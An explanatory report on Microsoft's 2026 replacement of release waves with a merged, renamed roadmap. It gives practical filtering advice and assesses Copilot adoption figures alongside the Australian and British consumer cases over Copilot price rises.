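Until 2026, Microsoft announced new features for its business applications in "release waves", with one plan for April to September and another for October to March. Jukka Niiranen, an independent adviser who writes a newsletter about Power Platform, points out in *The last release wave* (2026) that customers would normally have received the year's second plan in July. No plan appeared in July 2026, and on August 25 Microsoft confirmed that there would not be one. From then on, the company would announce each feature once it had committed to it.

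Microsoft expects most features to appear sooner under this system. That is plausible in the long run, because a feature approved in November no longer has to wait for the next plan. In the autumn of 2026, however, customers got less warning than usual because Microsoft did not start adding new entries to the roadmap until September, two months after the plan would normally have come out.

Microsoft said that products with fixed update schedules would keep them. Business Central, its accounting and operations software for smaller companies, gets a major update every April and October, as Dynamics 365 Lab's *The End of Release Plans* (2026) explains. Business Central customers therefore still had to prepare for an October update, but without the half-yearly document that used to accompany it.

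Many organisations had also planned around the waves. According to *Microsoft Ends Dynamics 365 Release Waves as Roadmap Planning Goes Continuous*, an article in the business software trade publication ERP Today, these organisations now have to design and staff their own reviews. Microsoft recommends holding them monthly or quarterly. This may be an improvement for large companies, since six months is a long time between reviews, but small ones will have to hold more meetings or, more likely, will not review the changes at all.

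Release Planner let users put together a personal selection of planned features. Microsoft did not transfer these selections, and the roadmap has no equivalent.

A less obvious loss is the "Enabled for" column in the old plans, which let administrators see at a glance which features would turn on automatically and which required a decision. Microsoft's last plan for Copilot Studio listed 19 features. Microsoft would enable 17 of them automatically, one for ordinary users and 16 for administrators and other specialists, and someone had to turn on or configure the other two.

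Microsoft's guide to the roadmap doesn't mention such a field. The information may be in an entry's description, as it eventually was for the Teams feature that detects a user's building, but administrators can't filter by it. This is a step backwards for them, because they need to know which changes will reach their users without approval.

### A worked example: only Outlook and Teams

Windows Latest told readers interested only in Office products that they would need filters or independent trackers. Office Watch gave more detailed advice: filter the list, bookmark the result, subscribe to a feed and export the data. An organisation that uses only Outlook and Teams could follow it like this:

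1. **Choose the products.** Select Outlook and Microsoft Teams in the Products filter. The page then shows every entry tagged with either one, which removes Dynamics 365 and most other business software.
2. **Choose the cloud.** Most organisations need "Worldwide (Standard Multi-Tenant)". Government customers should pick their own version.
3. **Choose the status.** "In development" and "Rolling out" are enough for a view of what is coming. A monthly review should also include "Launched", with the "New or updated" filter set to the last month.
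4. **Save the address.** The browser's address now contains the chosen filters. Bookmark it and send it to colleagues, who will see the same selection.
5. **Export the list.** Download the filtered entries as a CSV file, put the date in the file name and keep it.

The third step matters because features can change status quickly, as the Teams location feature did in June 2026. An administrator who checked monthly and excluded launched features from the list could have seen it as a distant plan one month and no longer seen it the next.

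Keeping the exported files helps administrators track changes to the roadmap. An entry shows when Microsoft last modified it, but the guide describes no way to see the earlier text or dates, and Microsoft may remove a cancelled or postponed feature. An administrator can match entries by ID number in two files exported at different times to see which dates have changed and which entries have disappeared.

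The filters work well for removing clutter from the merger but less well for removing AI entries. An entry about Copilot in Outlook can carry both product tags and so appear in an Outlook search, and Microsoft's guide describes no way to exclude a product. This is a minor nuisance for Outlook, since few of the Outlook entries on Planet's August list concerned AI.

### The trouble with the feed

Subscribing to a feed is the only part of the advice that may not work as described. In its blog post about the merger, Microsoft said customers could use RSS to follow a filtered view and referred them to its guide for instructions. Office Watch also recommended a filtered feed. But in the guide, Microsoft describes only how to subscribe to every feature on the roadmap or to a single feature.

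*Using the Microsoft 365 Roadmap* (pri2agarwalz, 2024), an older how-to on Microsoft's own blog, lists the same two choices as the guide. Microsoft may have added filtered feeds since then without updating the guide. Administrators should check that their feed leaves out other products before they rely on it.

If it doesn't, they will get either too many updates or too few. CloudScout's *2026 CW 06 Microsoft 365 Roadmap changes* (2026) counted 30 new entries and 74 changed ones in a single week of February, well before the business applications joined the roadmap. Someone who manages only Outlook and Teams would have to discard most of those. Subscribing to a single entry avoids the irrelevant updates but can't alert anyone to newly announced features. For this organisation, a bookmarked view and a regular reminder to open it would be safer.

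This also weakens Microsoft's answer to people who miss the release waves. Microsoft told them to build their reviews on "a saved filter and an RSS subscription", but its instructions do not explain how to combine the two.

### What the MCP server adds

The MCP server lets people ask an AI program about the roadmap instead of searching the page. Microsoft's example questions include which Outlook features it updated last week and what the status of a particular entry is. Microsoft also suggests asking the program to draft an email to a compliance team about features that are rolling out.

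The service is free and needs no Microsoft account, but the user must have an AI program that can connect to it. Microsoft's instructions cover several programs for software developers, including Visual Studio Code and Claude Code, as well as the Claude desktop app. Some of them require editing a configuration file. The AI program can use two functions to search the roadmap and fetch a single entry by its ID, and two more to do the same for Azure Updates, the list for Microsoft's cloud platform. A company that depends on Azure can ask about both lists in one place, which the roadmap page does not allow.

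The server has some limits that affect how far people can trust the answers:

- A search returns at most 50 entries at a time, so the AI program may have to make several requests to cover a long list.
- Search results contain shortened descriptions. A detail such as "off by default" could be missing until the program fetches the full entry.
- Microsoft refreshes the data once a day.
- An AI program sometimes answers without consulting the server at all. Microsoft suggests mentioning the roadmap by name in the question, or giving the program standing instructions to use the server.

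The server also has only public information, so administrators can't use it to check whether a feature has reached their own organisation. Microsoft offers a different service for that, Microsoft MCP for Enterprise. According to ERP Today, it gives AI agents read-only access to an organisation's own Message Center notices and service health reports.

Large IT departments have the most to gain from the MCP server, particularly if they already use AI agents or want to feed roadmap data into their own planning systems. An organisation that uses only Outlook and Teams can get nearly everything it needs by bookmarking the roadmap. In its July notice, Microsoft also presented the server as a substitute for the custom plans in Release Planner. It may well be a better tool for a technical team, but a finance manager who used to keep a list of Dynamics 365 features is unlikely to set up an MCP connection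 to get that list back.

### What independent trackers found

Independent developers have built several sites with functions that Microsoft's page lacks. A Guide to Cloud's *M365 Roadmap Tracker*, which was already running in April 2026, highlights changes since the previous day and flags late features. The *AI at Work Roadmap Explorer*, which takes its data from the MCP server, has a filter for business applications. Microsoft's guide lists no equivalent filter, so users of Microsoft's page have to select those products one by one.

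The Explorer links to Niiranen's newsletter and is probably his work. It has a page called "Coverage gaps", which suggests that its maker did not consider the merged data complete. On October 9, Niiranen (2026) wrote in *Do we have a roadmap now?* that the new roadmap "should have" replaced the release plans by then. Microsoft's deadline for moving the old entries was November 15, so entries missing in early October may still have been waiting to be moved. A gap that remained after Release Planner closed would be more serious, because customers could no longer check the old site.

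Trackers can also reveal mistakes in individual entries. One archive compares successive versions of Microsoft's *Planner* (2026), an entry about an AI chat feature in the company's task-planning app. Between April and the end of June, Microsoft changed the status from "In development" to "Launched" and the release phase from "General Availability" to "Preview". Under the definitions in Microsoft's August guide, a feature in preview should still count as "In development". A reader who filtered for launched features could have mistaken an unfinished one for a finished one. A longer list with more teams contributing will probably contain more of these errors, although the merger did not cause this one.

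### Costs of the merger and costs of the name

Most of the extra work comes from the merger. Even if Microsoft had kept the old name, administrators would have had to filter a longer list, replace their saved selections and correct their links to Release Planner. The merger didn't require all of these losses, since Microsoft could have added an "Enabled for" field to the roadmap or let people save a personal list there.

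The new name itself added little work. Existing users still had their bookmarks, and people coming from Release Planner had to learn a new site anyway.

The renaming did create some paperwork, so Office Watch had a point when it said Microsoft's assurance that customers need not act "isn't entirely true". Correcting the name in an organisation's documents is a small job, but Microsoft asked some customers to do it twice. On July 3 it advised Release Planner users to revise their documents and point their bookmarks to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap. Less than eight weeks later, it advised customers to replace that name with "AI at Work Roadmap". By late November, the heading on the page no longer matched the corrected documents.

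## Microsoft's earlier AI renamings and the change to "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap"

Microsoft kept the name "AI at Work Roadmap" for about twelve weeks. It had already used the phrase "AI at Work" in its marketing, but it was increasingly using "Copilot" in its product names. In mid-November 2026 it renamed the roadmap "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap".

### From Office to Copilot

In 2020, Microsoft began selling its Office 365 subscriptions for homes and small businesses as Microsoft 365, but it never dropped the Office name completely. On October 9, 2026, it announced "Office in Copilot", which lets people edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files inside the Copilot app.

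Copilot has had several names too. Microsoft first called its general chatbot Bing Chat, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). By late 2024, people with work accounts could use a free chat service called Microsoft Copilot, and some also had a paid licence called Microsoft 365 Copilot.

On December 16, 2024, Microsoft (2024) told administrators about two changes that would begin in mid-January 2025:

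- The Microsoft 365 app, from which people open Word, Excel and other programs, would become the Microsoft 365 Copilot app.
- Microsoft Copilot, the free chat service for work accounts, would become Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat.

Microsoft said it was changing the names "to simplify the user experience", but the change created a new problem by giving the app the same name as the paid licence. An employee could now use the Microsoft 365 Copilot app without having a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

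Even technology journalists lost track of the name changes. PC Gamer's *In a truly galaxy-brained rebrand* reported the app's name as new, then added a correction after Microsoft's press office pointed out that the app had been renamed in January 2025.

Microsoft also reversed a change to the web address. Microsoft (2025) announced in August that it would redirect people from an address beginning with "copilot" to one beginning with "m365", partly to reduce confusion. A year later, Microsoft (2026) announced a redirect back to the "copilot" address, also as part of an effort to simplify. An administrator who had updated staff instructions in 2025 had to change them back.

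The notice about the second redirect, dated August 13, 2026, also renamed the Microsoft 365 Copilot app the Microsoft Copilot app. Microsoft was merging it with the consumer Copilot app because, it told users, it wanted "a simpler, more cohesive experience for everyone". Work and personal accounts would share one app, but their data would stay separate. Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* welcomed the merger, arguing that the split had never made sense because people commonly want Copilot for both work and personal use.

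The shorter name cleared up some of the confusion from January 2025 because the app and the paid licence no longer shared a name, but Microsoft was slow to use it everywhere. *Microsoft 365 Message Center Archive*, a site that republishes Microsoft's notices, lists two from November, less than an hour apart, one about "Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat" and the other about "Microsoft Copilot Chat".

The table puts the Copilot changes next to the two changes to the roadmap.

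| Date | Earlier name | New name | Microsoft's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Microsoft 365 app | Microsoft 365 Copilot app | Simplify the user experience |
| January 2025 | Microsoft Copilot (work accounts) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Simplify the user experience |
| August 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot app | Microsoft Copilot app | Simplify the Copilot experience |
| August 25, 2026 | Microsoft 365 Roadmap | AI at Work Roadmap | One place to follow its products |
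| Mid-November 2026 | AI at Work Roadmap | Microsoft Copilot Roadmap | None found |

Microsoft announced the app's shorter name twelve days before it renamed the roadmap. If it had been following a single naming scheme, "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap" would have been the obvious choice in August. Microsoft may have wanted a broader name because of the coming merger, but it did not say so.

### "AI at Work" as a slogan

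Microsoft had used the phrase "AI at Work" for at least two years. Microsoft and LinkedIn published the 2024 edition of the Work Trend Index, Microsoft's annual study of how people work, under the title "AI at Work Is Here. Now Comes the Hard Part". The phrase describes the study's subject in that title, but in Jared Spataro's job title, "CMO of AI at Work", it refers to a part of the company's business.

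An example from outside Microsoft in the same year is weaker evidence. Middleton's *Exciting Updates from Microsoft Ignite 2024* (2024), a summary of Microsoft's annual technology conference written for the IT reseller Bechtle, puts the Copilot news under the heading "AI At Work". She may have borrowed the heading from Microsoft, but the phrase is ordinary enough that she could easily have thought of it herself.

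Microsoft also presented its plans for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio as the "Microsoft AI Business Solutions Roadmap" in an undated online session, *Engineering the Future*.

Microsoft therefore applied an existing slogan, "AI at Work", to the roadmap, and there is little sign that it was following a settled way of naming products. A vague slogan works less well on a page that people need to find again than in the title of a report, where it does no harm.

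### The new Copilot of September 25

A month after renaming the roadmap, Microsoft announced a redesigned Copilot app. Quickenden (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot*, a blog post from the same day, describes its three parts:

- **Home** brings together chat, Office in Copilot and Cowork, a mode in which Copilot carries out longer jobs such as preparing a report.
- **Code** lets people who are not programmers build small apps and dashboards by describing what they want.
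- **Autopilot** is an agent with its own identity and memory that keeps working when the user is away.

Quickenden jokes that Microsoft "love a new name, logo and story" but considers this much more than a new brand. He thinks Copilot was changing from an assistant attached to other apps into the place where people do their work. Rubino (2026) of Windows Central similarly called it a "strategic reset" in *The AI built for work*.

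Most customers had to wait for Home, Code and Autopilot. Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, reported that Home and Code would go first to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and that Autopilot would enter a private preview at the end of September.

Microsoft had introduced Autopilot as Scout on June 2, less than four months earlier. Companies often rename products that are still in testing, so that change alone is weak evidence of a habit at Microsoft. The roadmap, however, was a long-established public page, and Microsoft dropped its August name after even less time.

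By autumn, Microsoft was also removing "365" from the Copilot name in its announcements. It announced a new Anthropic model "in Microsoft 365 Copilot" on July 24 and another "in Microsoft Copilot" on September 1. It used the longer name once more on September 22, but not in any later headline on the roadmap page.

Microsoft also dropped "365" from the title of a monthly post for customers. *What's New in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Patton, 2025) covered the last two months of 2025. The post for November 2026 was titled *What's New in Microsoft Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026), and it appeared on a blog whose name had also dropped "365".

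The roadmap lagged behind. It still had its August heading seven weeks after the new Copilot was announced.

### The new heading in November

Microsoft changed the heading from "AI at Work Roadmap" to "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap" between November 14 and November 20, according to stored copies of the roadmap. The old heading also appears in a copy from November 12, and the new one in a copy from December 6.

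The start of that period is somewhat uncertain because a stored copy can preserve an outdated version of a page. The newest announcement on both earlier copies is from October 29, although Microsoft later listed others from November 5 and 11. Either the copies were out of date or Microsoft had not yet added those announcements.

A copy from November 30 makes the second explanation more likely. It has three newer groups of announcements, but the label "Latest" is still next to the October 29 group. It also lists Copilot Managed Runtime, a service for hosting apps, as both "Now available" and "Coming soon". These look like leftovers from an update in which Microsoft added all its November news at once. If Microsoft changed the heading in the same update, it probably did so on or soon after November 17, the date of the newest announcements.

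Microsoft also made its main Copilot announcements on November 17, at its 2026 Ignite conference. In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) wrote that the company's vision for Copilot was "becoming real for customers". Home and Office in Copilot were now generally available, Code would follow within weeks, and Autopilot was starting to reach Frontier customers.

No notice to administrators or press report about the new heading has come to light, though there had been both in August. Microsoft may still have sent a notice that independent sites missed, because Message Center posts differ from one customer to another, according to the *Microsoft 365 Message Center Archive*.

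Microsoft gave no reason for the change, and the timing fits several explanations. Microsoft may have wanted the roadmap to match the new Copilot as it became widely available, or it may have been late in applying the shorter name it had given the app in August. It may also have regretted a name the press had mocked, but that seems less likely because the criticism was more than two months old and the new name does not resolve the main complaint.

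### A change to the rollout dates

Between November 14 and 20, Microsoft also rewrote its explanation of the dates on the page, which matters more to administrators than the heading.

The rollout date could mean the start of the early (Targeted) release under the August name, but Microsoft says that under the November heading it is when a change begins to appear in the standard release.

If an entry gives March as its rollout date, an organisation on the standard release can now plan for March, provided that Microsoft's estimate holds. Under the old explanation, it might have had to wait until April or May. An organisation that gets changes early may now see the feature before the roadmap date.

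Microsoft did not say on the page whether it had corrected the dates of existing entries to fit the new definition. Until that is clear, administrators should check the dates of important changes in the Message Center.

### Old names left behind

Microsoft's November renaming was incomplete. On December 6, Microsoft was still advertising the "AI at Work roadmap webinar" on the page. The menu above Spataro's Ignite post links to the roadmap under a third name, "AI for Work Roadmap", which matches neither the August heading nor the November one.

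The change also left the independent *AI at Work Roadmap Explorer* with an outdated name.

### A more familiar name, but a less accurate one

The November name is close to the one Endicott suggested in Windows Central in August, and it largely resolves his complaint about consistency because it matches the names of the app, the blog and the monthly post. People who use the app at work will recognise it, while few customers would have recognised "AI at Work".

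The objection about accuracy is stronger against the name "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap". "AI" described only a minority of the entries in Planet's August list. "Copilot" describes no more of the roadmap's entries than "AI" does, and probably fewer, because every Copilot feature involves AI but some of Microsoft's AI features are not part of Copilot.

The new name also fits the merged list poorly. The business applications have some Copilot features but are not part of Copilot, just as they were not part of Microsoft 365. Someone looking for a change to Dynamics 365's accounting software has no more reason to check a Copilot roadmap than a Microsoft 365 one.

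Microsoft could reply that the name Copilot now covers much more than an assistant. People can edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in the Copilot app, and the menu of Microsoft's Copilot site also lists Outlook, OneDrive and Teams. If Copilot is becoming the name for the whole collection, the roadmap may just have been renamed before the other products.

On December 3, Microsoft was still selling the bundle under the Microsoft 365 name, in plans from Personal to E7. It also still promised innovations "from core apps to Copilot and agents" under the page's new heading, so Copilot is only one part of what the page covers.

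"Microsoft Copilot Roadmap" is also easier to misread than the August name. "AI at Work" was vague, so a reader might have opened the page to find out what it covered. The new name sounds precise enough that an administrator could reasonably take it for a list of Copilot features and look elsewhere for news about Teams.

The new name may mislead home users in a different way, because it drops the words "at work", which indicated that the roadmap was not meant for them. Microsoft still writes the roadmap for organisations, but the Copilot app now supports personal accounts too, so people who use it at home have more reason to open a page called "Microsoft Copilot Roadmap".

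## Whether Microsoft is pushing AI harder than customers want

The harshest critics of "AI at Work Roadmap" saw the name as another example of Microsoft forcing AI on customers who don't want it. Whether they are right depends on how many customers pay for Copilot, how much they use it, how often Microsoft includes it or turns it on without asking, and how easily people can refuse it. There is much stronger evidence that Microsoft pressures home subscribers than business ones, although the roadmap is written for businesses.

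### How many customers pay

Microsoft did not disclose sales figures for the paid workplace Copilot until January 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that follows the company closely, noted after the October 2025 results that there were still no sales numbers. Microsoft said only that all its Copilots together, including those for programmers and security teams, had more than 150 million monthly users.

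On January 28, 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had 15 million paid Copilot seats (individual user licences) and more than 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats in organisations. That is about one Copilot seat for every 30 Microsoft 365 seats.

The total passed 20 million in April and 30 million in July, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft did not update the figure of 450 million on either call, but it said both times that commercial seats had grown 6% in a year. The table's later figures for commercial seats are estimates that assume growth of 1.5% a quarter.

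| Date of results | Paid Copilot seats | Commercial Microsoft 365 seats | Share with paid Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2026 | 15 million | 450 million | 3.3% |
| April 29, 2026 | 20 million | 457 million (estimate) | 4.4% |
| July 29, 2026 | 30 million | 464 million (estimate) | 6.5% |
| October 28, 2026 | No new total | No new total | Unknown |

The share nearly doubled in six months, and sales sped up. Microsoft added about 5 million seats between the first two dates and about 10 million between the next two. But more than nine in ten commercial users had no paid Copilot when Microsoft renamed the roadmap in August.

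Office Watch called uptake "underwhelming despite enormous investment" in a September 1 article that gave no figure. This reasonably described the level of uptake but not its growth. The level would also look higher if only office staff were counted, because the 450 million seats include cheaper licences for frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff, who have less use for an assistant that drafts documents.

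Microsoft gave no new seat total in October, as Millward (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. The omission could mean that growth had slowed, since a company that has just doubled its sales would normally want to say so again. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that growth in Copilot revenue had accelerated (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), but her statement also covered the Copilots for programmers and security teams, so it doesn't show how the workplace version was selling.

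### How much people use it

Paid seats are a poor measure of use because employers buy them. Accenture, a consulting firm, had more than 740,000 seats by April, about 2.5% of the July total. A few managers made that purchase, and the seat count doesn't measure how many of Accenture's employees open Copilot or like it. It also leaves out people who use the free Copilot Chat at work. In January, Microsoft put their number at "multiples" of the paid seats.

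In January, Microsoft reported that its workplace Copilot had ten times as many daily users as a year earlier. In October, chief executive Satya Nadella reported that daily users had grown nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year.

Outsiders cannot work out what share of licence holders use Copilot on a normal day without the number of daily users behind these percentages. Some of the growth must come from the additional seats. Figures per person are better evidence that people find the product useful. In July, Microsoft said that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year, which more seats alone would not cause.

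The October figure is also hard to interpret because Nadella did not define a daily user. He gave it while describing the new Copilot, which serves both work and home users and has Office built in. If Microsoft counts everyone who opens the app, the total includes people who only edit a Word document there without asking Copilot anything. Endicott's joke in Windows Central, that AI use will rise if everything counts as AI, would then be partly true.

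Two other claims sound more precise than they are:

- **Engagement:** Microsoft said in July that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams". It did not explain what it counted as engagement.
- **High usage:** Microsoft said customers now reached high usage within days of receiving Copilot, when it used to take months. By high usage it means that more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a month. One question a month may be enough to count as active, and Microsoft did not say how many customers reach that level.

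User satisfaction with Copilot has also improved, but from a low starting point. Microsoft said in July that satisfaction scores had doubled in three quarters, and in October that satisfaction had risen by nearly another 20%. If both figures refer to the same score and its scale starts at zero, the score in autumn 2025 was at most a little over 40% of the maximum. Critics who formed their opinion of Copilot in 2025 were therefore judging a product that its users rated much lower than they did a year later.

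The most specific benefit Microsoft reported came from a trial at NHS England, which runs the English health service. Microsoft said employees in the trial saved an average of 43 minutes a day with Copilot, which NHS England is now giving to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Microsoft did not tell investors how the trial measured the time saved. If employees estimated it themselves, the figure is weaker evidence than if the trial had timed the same tasks with and without Copilot.

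All of these figures come from Microsoft, which decided what to publish. A useful independent survey would ask employees with a paid seat how often they used Copilot in the past week and whether they would keep it if they could choose. The second question matters more for judging whether Microsoft is pushing too hard, because people may use a tool every day just because their employer expects them to.

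### Bundles and default settings at work

Businesses can easily refuse the paid Copilot because Microsoft still sells Microsoft 365 without it, and more than nine in ten commercial seats don't have it. In May, Microsoft removed free Copilot from Word, Excel and PowerPoint at large organisations, so it seems to want paying users more than it wants everyone to have AI.

One way Microsoft encourages customers to pay is through E7, a more expensive bundle that combines the products in the existing E5 plan with Copilot, Entra identity software, and Agent 365, a tool for managing agents. Microsoft said in July that hundreds of large customers had bought millions of E7 seats within two months of its launch. The accounting firm EY had given it to 400,000 employees.

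Microsoft did not say whether the 30 million Copilot seats include those sold in E7. If they do, some of the rapid growth came from customers who may have wanted the package mainly for its security and management tools. The bundle encouraged those customers to buy Copilot but did not require it, since they could have stayed with E5.

Default settings put more pressure on people because they take effect when customers do nothing. In April, Microsoft made Agent Mode the default way of using Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In this mode, Copilot carries out several editing steps itself. This changes how Copilot helps people who use it, but they can still write a letter without it.

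A default that can cost customers money is a bigger concern. Microsoft sells Copilot Business licences to companies with up to 300 seats. From December 1, 2026, it planned to turn on usage-based billing for these companies, so employees' use of some services could add charges on top of the licence fee. According to Millward, the default limit is 4,000 Copilot credits per user per month, and the reseller who manages the licences can set it to zero.

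Anyone who knows about the cap can easily use it to refuse the charges. But small companies are the least likely to have someone who reads every notice, and a company that misses this change could get an unexpected bill. If Microsoft had left the billing off until a customer asked for it, only customers who chose to pay would have been charged, and there would have been fewer of them.

Selling AI also seems to have taken attention away from ordinary Microsoft 365. In April, Microsoft said its costs had risen partly because it spent more on advertising Copilot. In October, Hood reported weaker sales of E3, a more basic plan for large organisations, and of products sold separately. She blamed "sales execution" and said Microsoft was still working out how to balance these traditional products with E7, Copilot and usage-based billing. Growth in commercial seats fell from 6% to 5%.

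That is a small change, and Hood did not say that AI put customers off. A simpler explanation is that salespeople spent more of their time on the expensive products.

### Higher prices for home users

Home customers had much less say. Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia in October 2024 and in the rest of the world in January 2025, and raised the prices. In Australia, the annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

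In Britain, the Personal plan with Copilot costs £84.99 a year, 42% more than the £59.99 "Classic" version without it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). Microsoft moved existing customers to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out, and it did not offer Classic to new customers.

Most subscribers stayed after the price rise. By April 2026, Microsoft had nearly 95 million home subscribers, 7% more than a year earlier. Revenue from them grew 33%, mainly because the average subscriber paid more. In October, revenue growth fell to 17% as the price rise dropped out of the yearly comparison.

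These numbers don't measure how many subscribers wanted Copilot. Some surely did, but others may have paid the higher price because they needed Word and Excel and did not know a cheaper plan existed. If Microsoft had shown both plans side by side, the number of subscribers choosing each would have been good evidence of demand.

### The Australian case

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) believes many customers would have chosen Classic. It sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how the company presented the choice to about 2.7 million subscribers (ACCC, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*).

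Microsoft sent these subscribers two emails and published a blog post. The ACCC alleges that all three gave the impression that people had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. None of them mentioned Classic. To find it, a subscriber had to open the account settings, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid Classic to keep more people on the more expensive plan.

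If all 2.7 million customers paid the higher annual price once, they paid between A$108 million and A$135 million extra in total, depending on how many had each plan. The maximum penalty for each breach is at least A$50 million and can be far more, because the court can also base it on the company's gains or turnover. The ACCC is also seeking compensation for customers.

Microsoft has filed its defence, which the law firm Maddocks describes in Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). The company accepts that it raised prices and that the emails and blog post left out Classic. It makes four main arguments:

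- Subscribers pay to receive new features as they appear, so adding Copilot was a normal part of the service.
- Classic was a temporary offer to persuade people not to cancel, and it would not receive new AI features. Microsoft therefore had no duty to advertise it to everyone.
- The emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions.
- A blog post and a support article in January 2025 did mention Classic.

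Maddocks expects these arguments to face "real headwinds". Australian courts consider the overall impression a message gives an ordinary customer, and a later article elsewhere may not correct an email that left out the cheapest choice. The firm makes the same point about a setting for turning Copilot off, available since January 2025. The setting helped people who disliked the AI, but they could use it without learning that they could also pay less.

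This analysis seems right about the third and fourth arguments. Someone who wants to keep Word has no reason to start cancelling it, and few people look for a blog post before renewing a subscription. The first argument is a better defence of adding Copilot than of not mentioning the alternative. The court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis on July 20, 2026, so the allegations were still unproven.

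Microsoft's court defence is also relevant to the roadmap's latest name, because in it Microsoft described Copilot as "an umbrella brand for generative AI apps and features", which is narrower than a name for all its workplace software.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is also investigating whether Microsoft gave home subscribers clear information before they renewed. It opened the investigation on July 27, 2026. In *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA stresses that it has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year. Italy's competition authority also has a case about Microsoft 365 prices, according to the source list in Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*.

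These cases are the best evidence that Microsoft has pushed AI too hard, but they concern the Personal and Family plans. The ACCC states that its case does not involve business subscriptions. An administrator who consults the roadmap usually works for an organisation that buys Copilot separately or as part of a bundle it has chosen. The CMA is separately investigating Microsoft's business software, with a decision due by February 2027, but that inquiry concerns the company's market position.

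### Where Microsoft has held back

Early in 2026, Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot is becoming a lot more powerful soon* described Microsoft as "seemingly considering" scaling back AI in Windows 11. The same article listed many upcoming Copilot features for Microsoft 365, so any restraint applied to Windows, not to the products on the roadmap.

In April, Nadella told investors that Microsoft was working to "win back fans" of Windows and its other consumer products. He mentioned better performance on computers with little memory, simpler updates and a renewed focus on core features. He came close to admitting that Microsoft had neglected what users cared about, although he did not name AI as the cause.

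Microsoft may have become more careful about where it puts AI in Windows, but it had not given up on the idea. By October, Nadella was describing a plan to make every PC "a secure agent box".

Microsoft withdrew Excel's COPILOT function, which let people use AI in a spreadsheet formula. Office Watch points out that anyone who had already written such formulas then had to replace them. A company determined to put AI everywhere would be unlikely to withdraw such a feature. But without knowing why Microsoft dropped it, one can't conclude that the company was responding to customers who didn't want AI.

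### What Microsoft's executives say

Microsoft's leaders answer doubts about Copilot mainly by pointing to demand. In July, investors were looking for evidence that the company's spending on AI would pay off. Investor relations director Danielle Criste cited strong demand and increasing use, telling the Associated Press, "We remain very confident in the long-term return on these investments," in ABC News' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (2026). The seat figures support her on growth, but she was addressing shareholders, who want to know whether AI will make money, while customers can reasonably ask whether it is worth the price.

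Nadella came closer to addressing the customers' complaint in October, when an analyst asked about usage-based billing. He said Microsoft wanted customers to understand both ways of paying and didn't want them "to overbuy one thing". That aim is sensible but hard to reconcile with turning on the extra billing for small companies by default.

A Microsoft spokesperson said of the Australian case that "Consumer trust and transparency are top priorities for Microsoft", according to TweakTown's *Australian government sues Microsoft for 'deliberately' hiding Copilot-free Microsoft 365 plans*. Microsoft responds more fully in its legal defence. None of these replies addresses the roadmap's name.

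### From customer demand to a page title

Even complete sales and usage figures would not explain why Microsoft chose the name "AI at Work Roadmap". The new name did not turn on any features or raise anyone's bill, and an administrator who had left Copilot off on August 24 still had it off on August 26. Regulators are instead investigating pressure from prices, renewal emails and hidden options.

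Critics argue that Microsoft chose the name because Copilot was selling badly. For sales figures to support that, the name would have to be more likely if sales were weak than if they were strong. It is easy to imagine Microsoft choosing it in either case:

- **Weak demand:** Microsoft wants more attention for a product that most customers haven't bought, so it puts AI in the title of a page they visit often.
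- **Strong demand:** Copilot is Microsoft's fastest-growing workplace product, so it builds the rest of its range around AI.
- **Routine marketing:** the marketing department reuses a phrase it already has, whatever the sales figures.

The timing gives little reason to prefer either explanation. Microsoft renamed the page less than a month after reporting that Copilot seats had passed 30 million, which makes panic over sales less likely than it would have been in January. But only about one commercial user in 15 had a seat, so Microsoft still had plenty of reason to advertise. In November, after reporting another large rise in daily use, it gave the page a name that promotes Copilot even more directly.
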